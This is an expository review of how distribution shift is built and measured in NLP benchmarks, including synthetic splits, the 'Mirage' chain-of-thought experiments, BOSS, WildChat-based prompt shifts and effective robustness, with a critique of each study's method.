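A classifier that correctly labels 90% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones has 80% accuracy on the balanced set. The same classifier has 88% accuracy when nine in ten reviews are positive and 72% when one in ten is. Its AUROC stays the same apart from sampling noise, because AUROC compares positives with negatives regardless of how many there are of each.

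A researcher can also divide one real dataset along a line that a random split would ignore.

| Division | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| By length | Reviews of up to 100 words | Longer reviews |
| By unseen combination | "walk twice", "walk left", "jump left" | "jump twice" |
| By cluster | Nine of ten groups that a program formed from similar texts | The tenth group |

These divisions keep the source and labelling method constant, and the labels stay as valid as before because nobody edits the text. The intended shift is covariate, but class frequencies can also change, for instance if unhappy customers write longer reviews. Researchers can even them out by resampling. If the groups come from clustering, researchers may be unable to say how the held-out group differs from the rest.

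### Training a model from scratch

Even if a researcher fine-tunes a pretrained model only on short reviews, its pretraining data almost certainly included long ones. The cleanest design avoids this problem by training a new model only on a corpus that the researcher controls.

Suresh and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typing errors, so such errors should be new to the model. The model reads one character at a time, and each error keeps the word's length, so a misspelling can't break a word into unusual tokens.

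They looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features out of a large set. For an activation vector x of 512 numbers it computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz,

where z holds the strengths of 4,096 features, most of them zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x. When every word contained an error, nearly 30% more features became active than on clean text, and the increase was almost linear in the error rate. Unusual tokens can't be the cause here, so Zhu and colleagues' explanation is at best incomplete. But extra features aren't mistakes, and the experiment didn't measure this model's accuracy at any task.

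Suresh and colleagues also combined the two signs of unfamiliar text, a poor reconstruction and the use of rare features, into one score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ z_i · log((1 − p_i) / p_i).

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training text, and p_i is how often feature i is active in that text. Fine-tuning on high-scoring misspelt stories gave a final loss more than 3% lower than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring tenth. The gain is small, but it suggests that the score tracks something the model still has to learn.

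### The "Mirage" experiments

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler world to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The texts are short strings of letters, and there are two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learn to apply two operations in a row and write down the result of each.

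| Shift | Training | Test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The same pairs of operations | The same pairs | 100% |
| Task: new combination | The other three ordered pairs | Second operation twice | 0.01% |
| Task: new operation | First operation twice | Second operation twice | 0% |
| Length of text | 4 letters | 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters | 0% |
| Number of steps (Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned) | 2 | 1 or 3 | 0% |
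| Format: 5% noise (Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned) | Clean queries | Tokens inserted, deleted or replaced | 32.3% |

The errors follow a pattern. One model had trained only on the alphabet change followed by the move. When asked to apply the alphabet change to HUSP twice, which should return HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC but then moved the first letter to the end, as in training. In another test, the model wrote the wrong intermediate step every time, which scoring only the answers would have hidden. Every answer was still right because these two operations give the same result in either order.

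Zhao and colleagues conclude that such reasoning copies patterns from the training data and fails beyond them. They support this with a bound on the expected loss in testing:

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

R̂_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and Δ is the distance between the two distributions, from 0 to 1. The bound is uninformative for the experiments on new combinations and lengths. None of those test queries can occur in training, so Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss.

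In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to support any conclusions about reasoning models. The current version of the paper Goedecke criticizes largely answers this objection. Models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch behaved similarly to the small one, and on new combinations a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B got 8.5% right and a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B got 0.01% right.

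The narrow training data are a bigger problem. Two operations make only four ordered pairs, and a model that sees three of them can get a perfect training score by memorising each pair as a unit. Zhao and colleagues' own results suggest that variety helps. Performance at new lengths improved when the training texts varied in effective length, and models quickly learned unseen combinations when these made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. The 8B and 14B models have the same limitation, because they were fine-tuned on equally narrow data. The experiments show that narrow training, including fine-tuning, can produce a narrow skill, but they are weak evidence about how a broadly trained model would perform when its prompt explains the two operations.

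Goedecke also argues that applying fixed operations in order is computation, while reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning bad ones. That seems right, and nothing in these tasks gives a model a reason to abandon an approach. Another complaint is that the paper doesn't compare models with people, who also do worse outside their own field. This applies more to the word "mirage" than to the measured drop.

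### Can an edit change the right answer?

Tests with edited text usually assume that the edit preserves both meaning and label, as Li and colleagues put it in their survey. Typing errors in numbers break this assumption. For example, swapping two digits turns 45 minutes into 54, and a model that correctly solves the edited problem is marked wrong against the original answer.

In Zhu and colleagues' maths test, 77% of initially correct answers became wrong when an error changed a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. They describe their edits as preserving meaning, but also point out that nobody could recover the original number from the altered text. Part of the measured loss therefore probably arises because the answer key no longer matches the question. This doesn't explain all of the loss, since 33% of answers became wrong even when the numbers were intact. Test designers can easily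 avoid the problem by leaving numbers unchanged.

The same question applies to the noise in Zhao and colleagues' letter strings. If a meaningless token replaces one of four random letters, nothing else in the query reveals the missing letter. No solver could reach 100% on such queries if the answer key still expects the original letter.

Paraphrases need checking too. When Zhu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to repair typos in reading passages, the model rewrote content that the questions depended on, and accuracy fell from 73% to 13%. Paraphrasing test questions with a language model could do similar damage, so people should answer a sample of the edited questions before anyone uses them. Scrambling is easier to check. Golikov and colleagues checked theirs with programs that restore the original text exactly.

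Some edits change the answer on purpose. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* includes altered problems that have no solution, to test whether a model detects this. Scores on these problems should stay separate from scores on edits that keep the answer.

### Do synthetic shifts predict real ones?

Robustness to synthetic shifts often doesn't carry over to natural ones. The standard evidence comes from image classification. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compared 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions. Models that coped well with artificial changes such as added noise often did no better on newly collected photographs than their accuracy on the original test set would suggest. Training on larger and more varied data helped most with the photographs.

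The evidence on language is thinner. Li and colleagues' 2023 survey reports that methods that help with one kind of shift sometimes improve performance on another and sometimes make it worse. Even among synthetic edits, a model's accuracy on one kind is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Llama-3.3-70B solved 95% of Zhu and colleagues' maths problems in the original wording, 79% with swapped letters, 91% with simulated scanning errors, and 93% with words replaced by others that sound alike, as a speech recogniser might do. Each condition had only 100 examples, but the drop for swapped letters is too large to be chance.

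In a different test, transcripts from a real speech recogniser hurt performance more than sound-alike words did. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about Wikipedia passages, and its share of exactly correct answers fell from 60.0% with the original passages to 49.5% with automatic transcripts. The comparison is loose because the model was smaller and the task different. Still, real transcripts also contain split words and broken grammar, which a test that only substitutes similar-sounding words omits.

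Suresh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model so that transcripts would activate much the same features as clean text. Accuracy rose to 58.3% on the transcripts and 67.9% on the clean passages, so the gap only shrank from 10.5 points to 9.6. Most of the improvement was in answering the questions generally, rather than in robustness to transcripts. A study like Taori and colleagues', with many current language models and both synthetic and real versions of the same shift, would be much better evidence than any of these results.

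## How are realistic shifts built from real data?

Researchers build realistic shifts from existing text in two main ways. They train a model on one dataset and test it on another for the same task, or they split one large collection of texts by date, author or location. Switching datasets changes many things, including who labelled the data and by what rules. Splitting a collection keeps more of these things constant, but the resulting groups may differ very little.

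### Swapping in another dataset

GLUE is a long-used set of language-understanding tasks for comparing models. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the training data for eight of its tasks and adds 15 test datasets from other sources with the same types of label. For example, a classifier trained on sentences from film reviews is tested on full-length film reviews from IMDb and customer reviews from Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. Scores fell by about a fifth on average, and the best model, ELECTRA-large, dropped from 89.2% to 74.6%. People who had seen instructions and a few of the original examples scored only 80.1% on the new datasets, so part of the fall probably comes from test questions that are hard or badly labelled.

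Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, objected that researchers were choosing such datasets mainly for their popularity. SST and IMDb, a common pair for sentiment, both consist of film reviews. Their benchmark, BOSS, has one training dataset and three test datasets for each of five tasks: sentiment, toxic comments, inference (whether one text follows from another), finding names in text, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They chose the datasets as follows.

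1. Collect candidate datasets for the task and convert them to the same labels.
2. Pick a large and varied one for training.
3. Allow at most one test dataset per text source, such as Twitter or film reviews.
4. Discard candidates whose texts are too similar to the training data.
5. Train a baseline model on the training dataset and score it on all the candidates.
6. Prefer the candidates on which it does worst.

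For step 4, a model called SimCSE turns each text x into a vector e(x), known as an embedding. The similarity of datasets A and B is the cosine of the angle between their average vectors, times 100:

similarity(A, B) = 100 · cos(mean of e(a), mean of e(b)).

For sentiment, the training data were Amazon reviews, chosen because they cover 29 kinds of product. The baseline was T5-large, a language model that predates ChatGPT.

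| Candidate | Text | Average length in words | Similarity to Amazon | Baseline accuracy | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 55 | 100 | 90.9% | Training |
| DSC | Amazon product reviews | 130 | 86 | 95.6% | No |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to be hard | 14 | 57 | 47.4% | Yes |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | 132 | 49 | 89.3% | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 229 | 37 | 92.7% | No |
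| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 19 | 34 | 75.2% | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 20 | 25 | 49.9% | Yes |

Similarity is a poor guide to difficulty. IMDb is less similar to Amazon than DynaSent is, but the model's accuracy was almost twice as high on IMDb. DynaSent and Yelp have a similarity of 89, yet the model did well on Yelp and terribly on DynaSent. An average vector mostly reflects what the texts are about, whereas DynaSent is hard because its creators looked for sentences that models get wrong.

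The three datasets that Yuan and colleagues chose are also the only ones whose texts average 20 words or fewer. Short texts contain fewer clues, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to length rather than the new source. Two of the rejected datasets, DSC and IMDb, contain no neutral reviews, which probably made them easier.

Converting the labels causes further changes. Yuan and colleagues dropped Amazon reviews with two or four stars, which left unusually clear-cut training data. For toxic comments, the training labels come from a toxicity score, while one of the test datasets labels tweets as hateful or not. A rude but not hateful tweet could count as toxic under the first scheme and harmless under the second, so part of this shift is a concept shift.

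### Choosing test sets because a model fails on them

Step 6 is circular if the aim is to find out whether models fail on new domains, but Yuan and colleagues had a different aim. They argue that easy shifts make models look more robust than they are, and that a benchmark must be hard to keep measuring progress for years. This is a good reason to use a hard benchmark for comparing methods, since a test on which every method scores 90% can't show which is better.

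But the scores are then a poor estimate of how much accuracy a model loses on a typical new dataset. The baseline averaged 70.9% on the five sentiment candidates other than DSC, which also comes from Amazon. That is 20 points below its Amazon score. On the three candidates that went into BOSS, it averaged 57.5%, 33 points below its Amazon score.

When Yuan and colleagues chose test datasets, how badly a model did on a dataset sometimes counted for more than how different the dataset was from the training data. For question answering, they trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They kept AdversarialQA, although its similarity to SQuAD was 96, because people had written its questions to expose the weaknesses of models trained on SQuAD. They rejected SQuAD Shifts, which includes passages from the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon, although its similarity was only 43,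 the lowest of any candidate. They left it out because the baseline model scored 89.0 on it, only about four points below its 93.1 on SQuAD.

Choosing datasets because a fine-tuned model does badly on them also biases comparisons between models. Yuan and colleagues found that the large language models of the time usually did better on the out-of-distribution datasets than small fine-tuned models. On DynaSent, GPT-3.5 with a few Amazon examples in its prompt scored 77.2%, compared with 47.4% for the fine-tuned model. But DynaSent was included in the benchmark partly because of that 47.4% score. GPT-3.5's lead may well be real, though on the rejected Yelp and IMDb datasets it could have beaten the fine-tuned model by at most about ten points. GPT-3.5 may also have seen these datasets in training, and Yuan and colleagues consider a shift confirmed only if the data was released after the model's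 training cutoff.

Yuan and colleagues published results for the datasets they had rejected, as Koh and colleagues did for WILDS, so readers can see what effect the selection had.

### Splitting one collection by time, user or place

The second route needs a collection that records each text's date, location or author. To split by time, the researcher trains on texts written before some date and tests on later ones. To split by user, the researcher must put all of a person's texts in either the training set or the test set.

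*Wild-Time* (2022) gathers seven datasets whose content changes naturally over time. But a later date doesn't guarantee a large shift. Koh and colleagues trained BERT to predict star ratings from a million Amazon reviews written between 2000 and 2013, then tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. A second model, trained on reviews from those later years, was at most 1.1 points more accurate in any year. On Yelp reviews, the largest difference was about 3 points. People evidently kept using much the same words to praise and criticise products.

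Requests to a chatbot might change faster, because people are still working out what to use it for. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied such requests with a method called LENS. LENS simulates a company that fine-tunes a small model on past conversation logs and then gets different users.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the logs for *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations. They gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, each with a time, a rough location and a scrambled version of the user's IP address. Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 English conversations with distinct opening prompts and used only the first prompt and answer from each. They divided these prompt-answer pairs in three ways.

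| Division | Groups | Training data of the source model | Training data of the target model | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 equal portions in date order, called months | Every month up to an earlier one | Every month up to the test month | 64 |
| User group | Eight combinations of early, middle or late arrival and low, medium or high number of prompts a day | Another group | The test group | 56 |
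| Place | Nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo | Another place | The test place | 72 |

They fine-tuned three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B, on each of 27 source datasets, which gave 81 source models. For comparison, they trained target models on data from the group under test. They call these oracles, a term unrelated here to the oracle rule for choosing settings. In each of the 192 settings, the source and target models answered the same 100 prompts, which neither had trained on. GPT-4o then judged which answer was better or declared a tie, for a total of 57,600 comparisons. Because both models answered the same prompts, a hard set of prompts can't by itself favour one of them.

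| Division | MAUVE | Source model lost | Source model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

MAUVE measures how similar two collections of prompts are. The score is close to 1 for two samples from the same source and close to 0 for very different samples. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

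Seegmiller and Preum summarise their results as a "73% average loss", meaning that the source models lost 73% of the head-to-head comparisons, not that their accuracy fell by 73%. A model whose answers were always very slightly worse would lose every comparison. Two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons that aren't ties. Without the ties, the source models lost 54% of the comparisons for shifts over time, which is close to even. They lost 98% for shifts between user groups and 99% for shifts between places.

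### Could the training answers explain the result?

Each source and target model learned from answers as well as prompts, and the answers came from more than one model. GPT-4 wrote about 24% of the answers in WildChat, but its share varied widely over time. Zhao, Ren and colleagues suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money, and from January 2024 GPT-4 handled more conversations than GPT-3.5.

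This matters most for the division by time. A target model tested on prompts from early 2024 usually had more GPT-4 answers to learn from than a source model whose data ended in 2023. GPT-4's answers were probably better, and the judge was instructed to consider depth and level of detail. In this division the source models trail by only 7 percentage points, so better training answers could explain much of the gap, perhaps all of it.

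One could check this by having a single model rewrite all the answers, or by using only the conversations with GPT-3.5. Another option is to reverse the split, training the source models on late prompts and testing them on early ones. If those source models won, answer quality would be the likely reason.

For user groups and places, differences in the quality of the training answers are a much weaker explanation, because every pair of groups appears in both directions. If Californian users had better training answers than Parisian users, the Californian model should win on prompts from Paris, and the Parisian model should lose on prompts from California. Wins and losses would then roughly balance over all the pairs, but the source models won only 1% to 2% of the time.

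These lopsided results are hard to explain. User groups differ less than time periods as measured by MAUVE, yet the source models for user groups lost about twice as often. Part of the contrast comes from the design, because both models in the division by time train on many of the same months, while those in the other two divisions share no groups. A bias in GPT-4o, the judge, towards whichever answer it sees first is an unlikely cause, since it split the comparisons in the division by time almost evenly.

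Near copies may also help the target model. Seegmiller and Preum removed repeated prompts, but a template with a new message pasted in counts as a new prompt. When they read a sample of heavy users' prompts, they found several variants of one template. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing chat logs, similarly shows a distinct cluster of WildChat conversations asking for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. If such a template occurs in both the target model's training data and the test, the model has already been trained on almost the same request. But light users' prompts showed much less repetition, and the loss rate still varied little between pairs of user groups, with a standard deviation of 4 points, so near copies are at best part of the explanation.

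American states may look so different from each other because one or two heavy users wrote many of the prompts from each state. Both of the Massachusetts prompts that Seegmiller and Preum print ask for a "vividly detailed" story, and both from Pennsylvania ask for a script about college sports, though these are only a few examples. Language is another factor, because one of the supposedly English prompts from Paris is in French.

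Seegmiller and Preum calculated MAUVE for 72 pairs of random samples, but they report no head-to-head results for models trained on such samples. That comparison would be a simple and useful control, because two models trained on separate random samples from one user group should win about equally often on that group's prompts. If one of them lost 87% of the time, the cause would be something other than the shift. Until someone runs this control, the figures for user groups and places are weak evidence that instruction-following fails to carry over to new people.

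### Whose prompts are they?

A realistic split can still start from an unusual population of users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with the logs of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot for the general public. Among users active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot conversations, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. WildChat users as a whole looked most like Copilot's heaviest users. A later version of WildChat also has large spikes of templated prompts that look like automated traffic, but most of these came after the period that LENS covers.

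Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months and found that individuals changed their habits very little. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Seegmiller and Preum found that later WildChat prompts were generally longer and more exact about format, and suggest that users' expectations were changing. If WildChat resembles Copilot, new users are a likelier cause, and splitting the data by time also partly splits it by user.

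The user groups are imprecise because an IP address can change when someone switches networks, and several people can share one. An early, heavy user may therefore be counted again as a late, light one. These errors should make the groups more alike, so a loss rate of 87% is even more surprising.

### How large is the shift?

Comparing average vectors, as in BOSS, misses differences in spread. A forum where everyone discusses sports nutrition could have nearly the same average as one where half the posts are about sport and half about food. LENS uses MAUVE, which avoids this problem by comparing how the texts are distributed.

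1. Take 1,000 prompts from each side and turn each into a vector, using the language model's own activations.
2. Sort the vectors into clusters. Let P and Q be the shares of each side's prompts in each cluster.
3. Form mixtures R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1.
4. Measure how badly each mixture represents P and Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ P_i · log(P_i / R_i).
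5. Plot exp(−c · KL(P‖R_λ)) against exp(−c · KL(Q‖R_λ)) for all λ, where c is a fixed constant. MAUVE is the area under this curve.

If P and Q are equal, both divergences are zero and the area is 1. If they share no clusters, the area is close to 0. Values in between are not percentages of overlap. Suppose there are only two clusters, and half of one side's prompts fall in the first. With the usual c = 5, MAUVE is about 0.88 if 80% of the other side's prompts fall in that cluster, and about 0.51 if 95% do. The 0.54 that Seegmiller and Preum found over time therefore indicates a substantial shift, and the 0.05 between places indicates that the prompts have very little in common.

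BLEU, which measures overlap in words and phrases, averaged 0.57 for random samples, 0.49 between user groups, 0.24 over time and 0.16 between places. But perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was slightly lower for prompts from another user group than for random samples, perhaps because the models had already seen so much text in pretraining.

The result can also depend on which model supplies the vectors. Seegmiller and Preum's Δ-score is the chance that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the training data as a random training prompt, so 0.5 means no shift. Over time, it averaged 0.40 with vectors from Qwen2.5-14B but 0.50, indicating no shift, with vectors from Llama-3-8B.

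Despite these problems, a benchmark should report the size of its shift and the same measure for random samples from the same pool. Without these figures, a small loss of accuracy could mean either that the model is robust or that the two domains are similar, as with SST and IMDb, whose similarity is 85. A large loss on a small measured shift may have another cause, such as deliberately difficult questions or near copies in the training data.

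All the measures in LENS compare only prompts, so they would give the same values even if GPT-4 had written every answer on one side of the comparison and GPT-3.5 every answer on the other. A benchmark therefore also has to report where its labels or training answers came from and whether that source is the same in every domain.

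## How is the loss of accuracy measured?

The simplest measure subtracts a model's score in a new domain from its score on ordinary test data. With A_in for in-distribution accuracy and A_out for accuracy in the new domain,

absolute drop = A_in − A_out,

relative drop = (A_in − A_out) / A_in.

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 81% is an absolute drop of 9 points and a relative drop of 10%. Relative drops can be misleading when accuracy is close to 100% or falls to chance. When accuracy falls from 98% to 96%, the relative drop is only 2%, but the number of errors doubles. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a fall from 75% to 50% is a relative drop of a third, but the model is now no better than random guessing. A paper that reports a relative drop should also give the two scores. Both measures assume that the model answers every input. If it can decline, readers also need to know how often it answers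 and how often those answers are wrong.

### Is the new domain harder, or does the model transfer badly?

A low score in a new domain can mean that the training didn't carry over, or that the new domain is difficult for any model. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two by training another model on the new domain. Writing S→T for the score of a model trained on source domain S and tested on target domain T, they define

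source drop = (S→S) − (S→T),

target drop = (T→T) − (S→T).

It follows that

source drop = target drop + [(S→S) − (T→T)].

The term in brackets is the difference in difficulty, or how much worse a model does on the target than on the source when it is trained on the same domain it is tested on.

Suppose a sentiment classifier trained on book reviews has 90% accuracy on book reviews, and 78% on both tweets and kitchen reviews.

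| | Tweets | Kitchen reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Book model on book reviews (S→S) | 90% | 90% |
| Book model on the new domain (S→T) | 78% | 78% |
| Model trained on the new domain (T→T) | 80% | 88% |
| Source drop | 12 points | 12 points |
| Target drop | 2 points | 10 points |
| Difference in difficulty | 10 points | 2 points |

The source drops are equal, but tweets are hard to classify even for a classifier trained on them, which gets only 80%. Most of the loss on kitchen reviews is a failure to transfer. Labelling kitchen reviews and training on them would raise accuracy by 10 points, compared with 2 points for tweets.

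Either drop can be negative. If a model scores 70% on the hard domain it was trained on and 80% on an easier one, its source drop is −10 points. A model trained on the easier domain might score 90% there, which would make the target drop +10 points. Someone who looked only at the source drop would see an improvement and miss the failure to transfer.

A negative target drop means that the model does better on the target domain when trained on source data than when trained on the target's own data. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model trained on elementary mathematics that solves the warm-up problems in a graduate-level set, while a model trained on the graduate problems learns too little to solve even those. T→T is therefore an imperfect measure of the target's difficulty, since it also depends on the amount of target training data and the quality of its labels.

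Koh and colleagues measured a target drop on Amazon reviews from later years. Yuan and colleagues measured source drops on BOSS, so a good deal of the loss they report probably comes from the test datasets being harder in themselves.

### What the two drops showed in 2023

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark of seven tasks. Each has five or six domains with the same amount of labelled training data, so every domain can serve as both source and target. They tested 21 models on over 14,000 shifts, counting each model and training setup separately. Some were small fine-tuned models with at most 737 million parameters. The others, including GPT-4, were few-shot models, which get worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. For a few-shot model, a shift means the worked examples come from a different domain than the test question.

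The table compares the best fine-tuned model with GPT-4 on three domains per task. GPT-4 was given four worked examples. The first four rows show F1 scores, and the rest show how similar the model's text is to a reference text.

| Task | Fine-tuned, same domain | Fine-tuned, new domain | GPT-4, same domain | GPT-4, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
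| Inference | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Sentiment towards particular features | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Answering questions | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| Writing questions | 77.7 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Summarising | 63.2 | 62.0 | 64.1 | 64.0 |
| Writing titles | 65.1 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 |

GPT-4's drop was smaller than the fine-tuned model's in six tasks and equal in one, but a small drop doesn't make a model the better choice. In question answering, GPT-4 lost nothing and still scored 12 points below the fine-tuned model in new domains. It outscored the fine-tuned model there on summarising and the two sentiment tasks. These models are now old, so their ranking is of historical interest, but comparing any models by their drops alone can mislead in the same way.

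The worst drops can also be much larger than the average. DeBERTa-large, one of the fine-tuned models, lost 2.1 points on average in review sentiment, but its worst source drop was 9.6 points and its worst target drop was 10.3.

In most tasks, a model's score in a new domain was only weakly related to its score in the source domain. For fine-tuned models on the inference task, S→T scores had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with T→T scores and −0.28 with S→S scores. Differences in difficulty between domains accounted for 83% of the variation in source drops on that task and 96% in question writing, partly because the difference in difficulty is a component of the source drop. Differences in difficulty accounted for only 34% and 27% in the two sentiment tasks, where transfer losses were largest.

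If researchers test every ordered pair of domains, the average source drop equals the average target drop, because each domain is the source as often as it is the target. The two averages can differ when researchers test only some of the pairs. In Calderon and colleagues' invented example with three domains, both drops average 2.5 points over all six pairs. Over the three pairs where the target is harder than the source, the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop 1.7. A study that tests only on difficult datasets and reports only source drops will make models look fragile.

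Calderon and colleagues also prove that, with source and target drawn independently,

Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 · [Cov(S→T, T→T) − Cov(S→T, S→S)].

When scores in new domains follow the target's difficulty more closely than the source's, as they did here, target drops vary less than source drops. Measuring the target drop then gives a better estimate of the average loss from a handful of domain pairs, but it requires labelled training data from the target domain.

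### Target drop with many training domains

In a leave-one-domain-out test, the model f_{−i} has K − 1 source domains. Its source drop compares its average score on test examples from those domains with its score on the held-out one:

source drop_i = mean over j ≠ i of score(f_{−i}, D_j) − score(f_{−i}, D_i).

The target drop needs a reference model g whose training data include domain i:

target drop_i = score(g, D_i) − score(f_{−i}, D_i).

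If g trained on all the data from all K domains, it would have more data than f_{−i}, which might explain some of its lead. The researcher therefore trains g on fewer examples from each domain, so that both models train on the same total number. In the earlier example with four forums, the model for the gaming round trains on 600 posts from each of three forums, or 1,800 in total, so the reference model should train on 450 posts from each of the four. When all domains are the same size, the same reference model can be used for every fold, so measuring the target drop requires only one extra training run.

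Suppose the held-out model has an average AUROC of 0.96 on test posts from the three forums it trained on and 0.86 on gaming posts, while the reference model reaches 0.91 on the same gaming posts. The source drop is 0.10 (0.96 − 0.86) and the target drop is 0.05 (0.91 − 0.86), so about half the loss would remain even with gaming posts in the training data.

The target drop depends on how many gaming posts the reference model is trained on. If it were trained on only 1,800 gaming posts, it might reach 0.93, and the target drop would be 0.07. A report should therefore give the reference model's mix of training data. Comparing a random split with held-out datasets, as Fomin did, gives something close to an average target drop, because a random split puts examples from every dataset in the training data.

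### Effective robustness

Models that do better on the original test usually also do better on shifted data, so a new training method can raise out-of-distribution accuracy just by making the model better in general. In a study of image classifiers, Taori and colleagues proposed measuring how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its accuracy on the original test predicts. They called this effective robustness.

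Researchers first plot many ordinary models, with in-distribution accuracy on one axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the other, and fit a line. The points usually lie closer to a line after a logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In the notation of Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, the expected out-of-distribution accuracy of a model with in-distribution accuracy x is

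β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where expit reverses the logit, and w and b come from the fit. The effective robustness of model f is

ρ(f) = A_out(f) − β(A_in(f)).

Take an invented line with w = 1 and b = −1.

| Model | A_in | A_out | Absolute drop | Expected A_out | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, usual training | 95% | 88% | 7 points | 87.5% | 0.5 points |
| Small model, new training method | 90% | 82% | 8 points | 76.8% | 5.2 points |

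The larger model has the smaller drop and the higher score in both columns, so it is the better choice to deploy. But its out-of-distribution accuracy is only what its in-distribution accuracy predicts, whereas the new training method may be worth trying on larger models.

The best-known application to language is *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), which tested over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other question-answering datasets. Fully fine-tuned models lay close to one line whatever their architecture, and two training methods designed for robustness didn't lift models above it. Models given only a prompt, with or without worked examples, were well above the line. The effective robustness of GPT-type models fell as they were trained on more SQuAD examples,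 from 16 up to 1,024.

Shi and colleagues' work gives reason to doubt that the prompted models were really more robust. SQuAD is in-distribution only for models trained on it. A model without that training scores lower on SQuAD, so the line predicts a low score elsewhere, which the model easily exceeds. Shi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with image models trained on either ImageNet or YFCC. Each group looked more robust when the horizontal axis showed accuracy on the other group's dataset. They propose predicting from accuracy on both test sets at once. In another comparison, this cut the apparent advantage of the ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6.

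The best model on SQuAD did about as well on the other datasets as the best model with worked examples in its prompt, and scored over ten points higher on SQuAD. Someone who only wanted answers on new datasets would therefore have gained little from the prompted models.

### When the line fails or reverses

Out-of-distribution accuracy need not rise with in-distribution accuracy. If a shortcut improves accuracy in the training domains but reduces it elsewhere, models that rely on it more will score higher in-distribution and lower out of distribution. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue images from different hospitals. They retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks with ten random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data.

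For nearly every network, more training passes raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The networks' in-distribution accuracies spanned a narrow range, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers under a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Including these classifiers made the decline on the new hospital obvious. The team then found inverse relationships of varying strength between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy in four of five further datasets, including Wild-Time's text dataset of research papers. Other researchers' published results showed the same pattern for three inference benchmarks.

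Earlier studies may have missed such reversals because of which models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes over the data and plotted all ten networks together, the falling pattern became a vertical line. These classifiers had similar accuracy on the familiar hospitals but very different accuracy on the new one.

Where the relation is inverse, training-domain validation passes over the checkpoints that do best on new domains.

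Even when out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy overall, it can fall on a large group of examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 710 language models, from BERT to GPT-2, to recognise toxic comments. They then searched the 52,823 out-of-distribution comments and found a subset of 25,000 on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse.

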